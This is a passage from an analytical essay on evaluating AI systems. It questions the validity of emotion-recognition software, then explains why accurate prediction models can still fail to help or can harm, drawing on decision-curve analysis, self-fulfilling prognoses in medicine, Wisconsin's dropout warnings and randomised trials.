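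The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Neither believes that each emotion has a single facial expression, and Barrett and colleagues accept that many measurements taken together, including context, might eventually identify emotions well. The two sides disagree about how well richer data will work. Neither gives much support to a product that sorts still photographs of faces into six emotions.

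Researchers also disagree about how to read the same numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols updated the meta-analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found that an emotion and its full predicted expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The average correlation between the intensities of the emotion and the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. Witkower, Rule and Tracy concluded the opposite in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They noted that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and thought that Durán and Fernández-Dols had made it look smaller than it is by excluding some studies.

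Both readings are defensible because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is a respectable finding for a psychologist who wants to know whether faces and feelings are connected. The square of 0.30 is 0.09, so differences in the intensity of the facial expression account for about 9% of the differences in the intensity of the emotion, which is far less than a developer needs to judge individual applicants.

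### Does context solve the problem?

In 2021, Ong urged developers to stop classifying isolated faces and to build models that use several kinds of signal and consider the situation. Many have since done so with vision-language models, which take in images or video and produce text. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) gave one such model both a face and its context. The model predicted how positive or negative an emotion was, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the correct labels. The correlation was 0.68 when the prompt also had the model consider how expressive the face was, and 0.20 for a method without the language model.

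In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) tested how well AI systems read emotions in context in a workshop, where older software tends to mistake concentration for anger. They showed 60 online annotators 36 videos of a robot handing objects to people and asked them to describe the people's emotions in their own words. They then scored each system's output by how close it was in meaning to those descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860, compared with 0.771 for a conventional system that combined a face classifier with an object detector.

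Most of the gap has little to do with emotion. When Hong and colleagues made Gemini answer in the same format as the older system, with one emotion word and a list of objects, its emotion words scored 0.808 and the face classifier's scored 0.799, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini's list of objects alone scored 0.789, which makes a score of 0.860 hard to interpret.

In a second experiment, 40 people worked with a robot that deliberately botched a delivery and then adapted its apology to their apparent mood. They preferred the adaptive robot. Their preference is weak evidence that it read their emotions correctly, because people may like an attentive apology even from a robot that has misread them.

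Other results are worse. The baseline model in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) had an F1 score of about 0.24 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found. Circling the face in red or overlaying a heatmap of its movements lowered the score slightly.

### What counts as the right answer?

Most of these tests treat onlookers' labels as correct. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips labelled by listeners, then tested them on monologues by speakers who had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a scale of agreement where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, their audio model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers were, and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Most models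 scored around 0.3 against the speakers' ratings of how positive or negative they felt.

Human listeners had the same trouble. Their ratings of how calm or excited the speakers were did not agree at all with the speakers' own, so a model that copied listeners perfectly would have failed too. But El-Tawil and colleagues did find that one language model scored 0.8 on positive and negative feeling when speakers talked about something that mattered greatly to them. This is promising, but the same model had also labelled which monologues mattered most, and El-Tawil and colleagues say experts should do this in future work.

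Text has the same problem. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, compared participants' labels for their own emotions with labels from outside annotators. Agreement was about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Onlookers often disagree with each other, too. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) cites average agreement of around 60% between annotators, and replaces the single label on each face with a mixture of emotions. The mixtures were hard to check because there was no correct answer to check them against, so the researchers asked people to rate a sample of the faces with sliders and compared the results.

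Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that the difficulty is permanent. Inoshita treats the meaning of an expression as the spread of labels that a population of annotators would give it. Hiring more annotators gives a better estimate of the spread but does not make them agree. With realistic numbers of annotators, even the estimate is poor. If three out of five annotators call a face angry, the share of the population who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. A model can still report "angry" with 99% confidence, but Inoshita argues that this confidence is no evidence that anyone has recovered the meaning. Inoshita concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say.

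That conclusion also needs the moral premise, which Inoshita states openly, that a system should not have authority over something it cannot recover. The definition is open to question too, because it makes an emotion's meaning depend on what other people would call it. But defining the meaning as what the person feels would weaken the developer's position further, because even a perfect prediction of how 10,000 strangers would label a face would not show what the person felt.

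People's own reports are imperfect too. Some people cannot put their feelings into words, and a bored job applicant has good reason not to say so. Barrett and colleagues found no physical measurement that reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Comparing several measures helps, but Coston and colleagues warn that a second measure may have the same faults as the first.

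A developer can therefore choose among claims, some much easier to support than others. The developer needs only viewers' judgments to support "Most viewers would think you look annoyed", which could be useful to someone practising for an interview. To support "This applicant is annoyed", the developer needs the applicant's honest report at the time, and preferably other evidence as well. The developer could also make no claim about emotions and say only that the software predicts some later event, such as a caller hanging up. Coston and colleagues call this predictive validity, and one advantage is that the developer can count how many callers hung up.

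### Bias minimization

Ong's main example of bias is a study of two commercial emotion-recognition programs. The programs consistently rated Black athletes as showing more negative emotions than white athletes, even when the researcher controlled for how intensely the athletes smiled. The result does not establish what any of the athletes felt, and other facial movements may have differed. Still, an employer who used such a program to look for cheerful applicants would risk marking down Black applicants who smiled as much as anyone else.

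Training data are one source of such bias. If a dataset contains few people from a group, the software has little chance to learn how they look. A developer can detect this fairly easily by counting, but has to know which groups to count. For example, Barrett and colleagues mention that some people lack certain components of the facial muscles, and a dataset is unlikely to record this.

Labels are a less visible source of error. Developers often pay online workers to label thousands of faces, and Ong lists many ways this can go wrong, including vague instructions, language barriers, different cultural ideas about emotions, and boredom. The usual remedy is to average several ratings of each face, which reduces random mistakes but not shared prejudice. Suppose each rating is the right answer plus a shared bias *b* and an independent random error with variance σ². Averaging *n* ratings reduces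 the variance to σ²/*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. If raters tend to see Black faces as 0.3 points angrier than they are, going from 3 raters to 3,000 will tend to bring the average closer to a score that is 0.3 points too high.

The developer may never notice, because it usually tests the software on labels from the same kind of rater. Software that has learned the prejudice perfectly will get a perfect score for every group, so an audit that compared accuracy across groups would find nothing wrong.

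Labels also depend on what else the raters have seen. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted neutral to scowling faces as "calm" or "upset". Those who saw mostly scowling faces became slower to call a face upset, while those who saw mostly calm faces became quicker to see anger. So two teams of careful, unprejudiced raters could label the same face differently because one team had seen angrier faces beforehand. Upbringing also matters, since children from physically abusive homes more readily see anger in ambiguous faces.

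Labels that do not depend on onlookers would give better evidence of fairness. A developer could ask people from each group to report their own feelings, and compare the software's errors against those reports. It could also generate artificial faces that make identical movements but differ in skin colour, age or sex, and check whether the software's answers change. The artificial faces would isolate the effect of appearance, but the developer would still need the self-reports to find out whether real people from different groups express the same feeling in different ways.

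Mohammad also worries that recognising only some ways of expressing emotion sends users the message that only those ways are normal. An error rate would not capture this effect. An autistic applicant might learn to imitate the approved smile, and the software's accuracy for autistic applicants could then appear to improve.

### Generalizability

Developers test whether a system generalises by holding back some data, but the result depends heavily on where those data come from. Barrett and colleagues give figures for software that detects facial movements, which is the easier of the two jobs. Accuracy was about 99% when the training and test images came from the same database, and about 90% when they came from different databases that were both made in ideal conditions. In a 2017 competition that tested 38 algorithms on images from everyday life, it fell below 83%. A developer could honestly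 report any of these figures, but only the last helps much in predicting how well the software would work with a camera in a shop.

Extra training data can even make a model's predictions worse. El-Tawil and colleagues gave their audio model further training on actors' ratings of their own emotions. Its score for predicting other people's ratings of their own positive and negative feeling on the unscripted monologues then dropped from 0.26 to 0.04. They think this happened because the extra recordings were acted.

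Culture is another obstacle. Barrett and colleagues cite research showing that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western psychologists associate with fear. As of 2019, Barrett and colleagues could find no study that had measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. Even between Japan and the West, the cross-cultural study from Cowen and Keltner's side found that many facial movements differ in intensity while reflecting similar experiences, so software with a threshold set on American faces might misjudge how strongly Japanese customers feel.

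Ong points out that developers have an incentive to avoid this sort of variety, because adding more varied people and expressions makes the task harder and lowers the accuracy figure, at least for a while. Most datasets also cover only six to eight emotions, and software with no category for embarrassment will label it as something else.

The problem is worst when an Operator wants to use the software on a population the Developer has never studied. Ong's examples are software trained mostly on white faces in Europe or the US and deployed in Asia, and software trained on adults in general and deployed among the elderly. The Operator cannot inspect or retrain the model, and the Developer, who can, has no reason to pay for it. Ong therefore wants the Operator to supply data and demand proof before signing the contract.

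It is sensible to make the demand when the Operator has the most leverage. But Ong has the Developer use the Operator's data both to retrain the system and to evaluate it. If the same clips are used for both, the system may do well because it has already been trained on the answers. The Operator should keep some of the data to itself until the retraining is over, and nobody who appears in that data should appear in the data used for retraining.

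It also needs more data than it might expect. Suppose a bank holds back 1,000 clips of its customers, and 50 of them (5%) show anger. If the software catches a quarter of those 50, the margin of error puts the true rate anywhere from about 13% to 37%. For a minority that makes up a tenth of the customers, the bank would have about 5 clips of anger, from which it could conclude almost nothing. It would have to film more people or deliberately collect more clips of anger. If it did the second, it would need to correct for how often anger really occurs before predicting how many alarms would be right.

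Small Operators may be unable to do any of this. A school or a shop has few clips and little bargaining power, and the people in the clips should have consented to being filmed. Similar Operators could pool their data and commission one test, provided that their populations are also similar. Whoever runs the test should repeat it, because Coston and colleagues note that a system can lose accuracy when the population changes or when people adapt to it. For example, applicants will smile more if they know that the system measures smiling.

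### Transparency and accountability

Ong recommends two documents for the disclosures that the last sub-principle requires. A model card describes the model's intended uses and how well it performs, including in different conditions and for different groups. A datasheet describes the data, including how the developer collected them and who the people in them are. For emotion software, the most useful entry might be who labeled the data and what question they were answering, because readers can then tell whether a 90% score refers to people's feelings or to strangers' impressions of them.

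In practice, model cards are patchy. *Model Cards Revisited* checked ten published cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation frameworks. Five of the cards were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, and five had been praised in earlier studies, so the sample should, if anything, be better than average. All ten described the quality of the training or evaluation, and six assessed the risks of using the model. Only one gave details of an audit, and none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time or what factors affect its accuracy.

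Those last two omissions matter most for generalizability, because an Operator needs that information to judge whether the model suits its own customers. The ten cards mostly covered language, speech and image models, so a specialist vendor of emotion software might do better or worse. *Model Cards Revisited* suggests that the original template is part of the problem, because it put "ethical considerations" in a vague section at the end.

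A better template would help, but a full card can still mislead, because developers write their own cards and choose which tests to report. Coston and colleagues also criticise checklists that ask whether a team has completed every step before release, because such checklists assume that release is the right outcome and encourage people to brush concerns aside. They would rather the team discuss whether an algorithm is appropriate for the task at all. That discussion could quickly rule out software that claims to read applicants' honesty from their eyebrows.

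Outside audits address the problem of developers evaluating their own systems. Ong suggests that regulators could copy the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long tested companies' facial-recognition software under many conditions and across demographic groups. Ong would also have companies appoint engineers to attack the design, look for biases and try the system on unfamiliar data.

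The comparison with facial recognition is limited, because an examiner who tests whether software can match two photographs of the same person knows who is in them. An examiner of emotion software needs another source for the right answers, and if they come from onlookers, the audit will certify only that the software agrees with onlookers. Coston and colleagues apply validity to audits too, and count an audit as valid only if it evaluates the quantity it is supposed to evaluate. Auditors could still usefully test the movement detector, check for differences between groups and publish the false-alarm rates that researchers have often left out.

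Most Operators learn what a system can do from its advertising. On its website in 2018, Microsoft promised that its Emotion API would detect emotions including contempt and disgust, and described them as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett and colleagues quote this description, and their review found insufficient evidence for it. Ong wants advertisements for emotion AI to include limitations and risks, as those for medicines do, and to state who was in the training data and what they were doing when it was collected.

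Barrett and colleagues' advice to readers of emotion research would also suit these advertisements. They recommend saying "emotion inference" instead of "emotion recognition", "facial movements" instead of "emotional expressions", and "agreement" instead of "accuracy". A developer who followed this advice would have to replace "detects anger with 91.5% accuracy", perhaps with "Detects scowls. In a test at one service counter, about one in five of the customers it flagged said they were angry, and it missed three-quarters of those who were."

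Few companies would volunteer to print that. Ong accepts that honest advertising reduces sales in the short term, but argues that customers will lose confidence in a product that they find falls short of its claims. This is plausible where customers can discover the shortfall. A call centre might notice that the callers its software flags are mostly calm, but an employer who uses such software to reject applicants never sees how they would have done in the job, and may remain satisfied with it for years.

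## Why can an accurate system fail to help, or do harm?

None of Ong's four sub-principles requires a developer to measure what happens to the people whose emotions its software reads. In the abstract of the 2021 paper, Ong writes that Provable Beneficence "rests on proving the effectiveness of the AI", but uses "effectiveness" in a narrower sense than is usual in medicine. A drug is effective if patients who take it do better than they otherwise would, whereas Ong considers an AI effective if it performs its function, which for this software is recognising emotions.

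### From output to outcome

An accurate output can help someone only if it changes a decision, somebody acts on that decision, and the action improves the outcome for that person. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that institutions should treat a predictive system as a change of policy and judge it by its results.

An accurate system may fail to help because decision-makers ignore its output. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which a randomly chosen group of caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely disregarded its recommendations. Hospital staff may also stop paying attention to a system that raises too many alarms, and they will then dismiss some correct alerts too. One outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for sepsis,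 a life-threatening response to infection, found that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

A decision may also lead to no action, as when a school counsellor agrees that a student needs a tutor but has none to offer. Or the action may not work. Extra algebra lessons may do little for a student who is missing school to look after a sick parent.

The losses add up quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 students are going to drop out and a system flags 80 of them. Counsellors follow up 60% of the flags and can offer help in half of those cases, and the help keeps a quarter of the students who receive it in school. The system then keeps 80 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 6 students in school, minus any whom the counsellors would have helped anyway. Improving the software to flag 90 of the 100 would keep less than one more student in school,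 while hiring enough tutors to help everyone the counsellors followed up would keep six more.

Benefit is also harder to observe than accuracy. It is E[*Y*(with the system)] − E[*Y*(without it)], where *Y* is the outcome and E is the average over the people affected. As *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) points out, we see only the outcome of the decision somebody actually made. A school can observe whether a student graduated after ten hours of advice, but not whether the same student would have graduated after none.

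### The cost of errors

Overall accuracy counts every error equally, but missing a cancer is usually much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Decision-curve analysis, a method that medical researchers introduced in 2006, takes this into account. It uses the formula

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

TP is the number of people the system flags correctly, FP is the number it flags wrongly, and *n* is the number it assesses. The threshold *t* is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Each false alarm therefore cancels a ninth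 of a correct flag.

Suppose a system assesses 1,000 people, of whom 10% have a disease. It flags 80% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who do not (its specificity). That gives 80 correct flags and 180 false alarms. At a threshold of 0.1, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 × 1/9 = +0.06, which is worth as much as finding six cases per 100 people with no false alarms. At a threshold of 0.4, the system is still 80% accurate, but its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 × 2/3 = −0.04, so doing nothing would be better.

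The system also has to do better than the two simplest policies, which are to act on everyone and to act on no one.

| Threshold | Use the system | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.076 | +0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.04 | −0.50 | 0 |

The system is the best of the three only for thresholds between about 3% and 31%. It flags 260 people, of whom 80 (31%) have the disease, so a doctor who would act only at a higher risk should not act on a flag. Another 20 people have the disease among the 740 it does not flag (about 3%), so a doctor who would act at a lower risk should treat those 740 too.

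The result depends on who chooses the threshold. In medicine, the doctor usually considers both kinds of error from the patient's point of view. With surveillance cameras, the Operator may choose the threshold, while the person wrongly stopped bears most of the harm from a false alarm. If the Operator set the threshold at 10% and the people under the cameras would have set it at 40%, the same system would score +0.06 at the Operator's threshold and −0.04 at theirs.

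"Net benefit" is a misleading name, because the formula counts correct flags and assumes that acting on a true positive helps. Vickers and colleagues explain that the threshold normally reflects the effect of treatment implicitly. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. It is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. If the drug did nothing, no risk would be high enough to justify it, but a researcher who mistakenly used a threshold of 10% would still calculate a net benefit of +0.06.

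### When a prediction changes the treatment

A model can correctly predict who will die and still be a bad guide to who should get treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients with the best chance of living another six months, and uses its old records to build a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

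Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. In this invented example, radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the first group and from 68% to 70% in the second.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Deaths, fast-growing | Deaths, slow-growing | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Only patients predicted to survive | 80 | 30 | 110 | 0.75 |
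| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 60 | 32 | 92 | 0.64 |

The last column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model tells two groups apart. Here, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a model that sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Under the old policy, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 90 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was (70/110 + 60/90)/2 ≈ 0.65. Under the new policy, it is (70/90 + 80/110)/2 ≈ 0.75.

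The hospital has caused 20 extra deaths, yet its model appears to have improved. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly. Without treatment they do even worse, which makes them easier to tell apart from the others. Treating only the patients with fast-growing tumours would have saved just as much radiotherapy and caused two extra deaths, but the AUC would have fallen slightly.

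The model predicted survival, but the hospital needed to know how much radiotherapy changes survival. Radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points to survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 2 for those with slow-growing ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to improve treatment decisions model the treatment's effect directly, or predict how each patient would do under each treatment.

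Their theorem covers a simple setting in which the patient's characteristic, the treatment and the outcome each have two possible values. The hospital treats a patient if the model's predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The old policy was the same for everyone, so the hospital treated either all the patients or none.
- The new policy treats one group and not the other.
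- The mix of patients is the same before and after.

Under these assumptions, some models will harm a group of patients while their AUC stays the same or rises. The AUC cannot fall if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group and no group's outcome is certain. The model does harm if the hospital withdraws a treatment from a group that the treatment was helping, or gives one to a group that the treatment hurts. In the tumour example, radiotherapy makes survival more likely in both groups, and the hospital withdraws it from the group it helps most. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so a more accurate model would have been no safer.

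The same reasoning shows what a change in AUC means in each case, if the change in treatment made any difference.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

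A model's AUC can therefore fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a model classifies 100 of a clinic's patients as at high risk of a heart attack and 100 as at low risk. Without treatment, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have one. The clinic gives the high-risk patients a preventive drug, and only 15 of them have a heart attack. Total heart attacks fall from 50 to 25, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now much closer. A clinic that monitored only the AUC might stop using a model that had helped halve the number of heart attacks.

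The theorem's setting is much simpler than a real hospital, where doctors consider many characteristics and rarely treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to future work. Their definition of harm also covers only the predicted outcome, so it ignores the side effects that untreated patients avoid. But their simulations produced harmful models without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. Doctors also already make such decisions. For example, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

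An accurate model can also perpetuate old injustices. If a hospital has long given one group of patients worse care, those patients will have died more often, and a model trained on its records will correctly predict that they will die more often in future. If doctors then withhold scarce treatment from them because of their poor prognosis, the group will suffer again. The recorded deaths are real, so checking the labels for errors would not reveal the problem.

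### Calibration and retraining

The hospital would have had some warning if it had checked the model's calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is calibrated, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival will survive. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer might then hear that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy.

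In the tumour example, the model was calibrated on the old records, so it gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival. After the change of policy, only 20% of them survive. For slow-growing tumours, the predicted and actual survival rates are still both 70%. The hospital would know that patients with fast-growing tumours were doing worse than predicted, but not why. They might have been sicker than before, or another part of their care might have changed. To find the cause, the hospital would have to look at who had stopped getting radiotherapy.

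Good calibration is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. A developer who showed perfect calibration before and after release would therefore have shown that the model had no effect on anyone's chances. The heart-attack model would fail the same check as the tumour model, because it predicts 40 heart attacks among high-risk patients and only 15 occur. An evaluation has to establish whether patients did better or worse than predicted, and why.

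The usual remedy for a model that has become inaccurate is to retrain it on recent data, but here that would entrench the harm. The new model would learn that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive and 70% of those with slow-growing tumours do. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75, and the hospital would go on choosing patients for radiotherapy in the same way. The new data would include nobody with a fast-growing tumour who had received radiotherapy, so they could not show that radiotherapy would have saved 20 lives.

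The hospital would also fail to notice if the treatment improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure less than a 10% chance of survival, and a hospital therefore refuses them ECMO. Fewer of them may then survive because they no longer receive it. If ECMO later became good enough to save many of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would not be giving ECMO to any of them.

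Doctors had this problem before AI. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss it in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, using the example of coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. When the patient dies, the prediction appears correct even if the patient would have recovered with treatment, so the doctors can't see the mistake or learn from it. Software could repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it.

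*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for cases in which doctors treated patients despite a poor prognosis. That would help the hospital in the tumour example as long as it kept its old records, which include 100 patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy. But the records would become less relevant as treatments changed, and if every doctor followed the model, there would be no new exceptions to learn from.

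### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A system can also be accurate, do no apparent harm, and still add little to what people could have done without it. Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has run the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 pieces of information to estimate each student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labels students in grades 5 to 8 as low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors use the labels to decide which incoming high school students to look at first.

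The predictions are good. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined about 215,000 students who received a score in grade 8 and whose later results were known. About 97% of the students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

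To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system labels a student high-risk when their estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, is below 78.5%. Students just on either side of that line are almost identical except that those below it are labeled high-risk and those above it moderate-risk. If the high-risk label brings useful help, students who just qualify for it should graduate more often than those who just miss it.

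Students who narrowly qualified for the high-risk label graduated more often than those who narrowly missed it, by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. For a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The data are therefore compatible with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit. An increase of 5 points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Even with nearly a decade of data, only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included in the estimate.

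The design is also limited to measuring a label's effect on students near a cut-off, so it cannot show whether the system helped students far below it, or whether schools did better with the system than they would have without it. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools found a small fall in chronic absence after a year, but no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

The result may have been weak because schools did not know how to act on the labels or could not afford to. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see them, although Perdomo and colleagues left those districts out of their main analysis. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a programme that combined data with advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points.

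Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as its size and average income. They looked at the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk under each model, about the share who receive a high-risk label. Of the students selected using the individual model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using the school-level model.

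The individual model was more accurate, but the difference may not matter. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is roughly 7,150 students. If tutoring raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 points, tutoring either group would produce about 360 more graduates, assuming it works equally well for both. Perdomo and colleagues suggest it might even work better for the group chosen by school. Those students had higher attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating.

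Knowing which schools need help also makes other remedies possible, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The main drawback of targeting schools is that it overlooks struggling students in good ones. The individual model gave about 10% of students in the test data less than a 90% chance of graduating, but selecting by school left them out of the high-risk group. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places like New York City.

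Comparing accuracy across groups would also have been misleading. The system's scores understated most students' chances of graduating, but they were closer to the truth for non-White students than for White students. This greater accuracy could put non-White students further down the list for help. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

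### When accuracy is good evidence

Accuracy is much more informative when people already know how to respond to a correct output and know that the response works. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients have an infection that kills 30% of those who go untreated and 10% of those who get antibiotics. A new test finds 80 of the infections, while the old one found 60, and it raises no more false alarms. If doctors treat everyone the test flags, 20 more infected patients will get antibiotics and about four fewer will die. Doctors would therefore have good reason to prefer the new test without measuring deaths again.

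The calculation assumes that doctors follow the test and had not already spotted the extra 20 patients. It also assumes that those patients benefit from treatment as much as the others, which is not always true of cases that only a more sensitive test can find. For example, Vickers and colleagues note that finding low-grade prostate cancer counts as overdiagnosis, since only high-grade cancer benefits from early treatment. Making software better at finding prostate cancer of any grade could therefore mainly cause more unnecessary treatment.

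*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) turns this reply into a statistical method. The method applies when a developer has tested one model in a randomised trial and then builds a more accurate one. Running a new trial for every update is often impractical, so the method uses the old trial's data to calculate the best and worst results the new model could have.

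Their central assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They also assume that doctors rely more on a model that performs better for a particular kind of patient, and that this reliance improves outcomes when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong. Suppose the old model was right about 850 of 1,000 patients, and the new one is right about those 850 and 100 more. If the new model also performs at least as well for every kind of patient, those 950 should do no worse with it. The other 50 might do worse, because doctors would be more inclined to believe the new model's mistakes. If 40 of those 50 survived with the old model, these assumptions alone could not rule out that all 40 would die with the new one.

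If the trial included two models, the developer can partly check the central assumption by looking at patients about whom one model was right and the other wrong. If those patients did better on average when their doctors had the wrong prediction, the assumption is false. The assumption could pass this check and still fail for some patients or for a future model.

The tumour example violates this assumption, because when the model correctly predicts that a patient with a fast-growing tumour will die, the hospital withholds the treatment that might have saved them. Zhang and colleagues' method is best suited to diagnosis, where an expert can establish the right answer later and the prediction does not change it. A model's reading of an X-ray does not affect whether the patient has pneumonia, but predicting that someone will die or drop out can affect whether they do. Even for diagnosis, the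 method needs data from at least one randomised trial, so a developer who uses it still needs some measured outcomes.

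## What have trials that measured benefit directly found?

Several large randomised trials have measured how AI affects people as well as how accurate it is, with mixed results. Chatbots did not help members of the public identify illnesses, even though the chatbots could identify them correctly. A tool that improved clinicians' notes did not measurably improve patients' recovery, and a mathematics tutor that raised pupils' practice scores lowered their later grades. The best result so far comes from breast screening, where AI greatly reduced radiologists' workload without clear harm to the women screened.

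### Choices in designing a trial

Researchers first have to decide whom or what to randomise. Suppose a court wants to know whether risk scores help judges decide whom to release before trial. It could randomise cases, so that each judge sees a score in half of them. But judges may learn from the scores what to look for and apply this to their other cases, in which case the comparison would understate the scores' effect. Randomising judges avoids most of this problem but requires more cases, because cases before the same judge tend to turn out alike. Statisticians multiply the required sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per judge and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same judge. With 90 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.0056, the court would need about 1.5 times as many cases.

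A trial measures benefit relative to a control group, which for a therapy chatbot could be people on a waiting list, using an ordinary self-help app or seeing a human therapist. The waiting list is the easiest to beat, partly because people feel better when they are doing something about a problem, and partly because those still waiting know they have received nothing.

Researchers should also name one primary outcome and register it publicly before they see any data. A team that measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless system, and tested each at the usual 5% level, would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" result. The team could then publish only the significant results.

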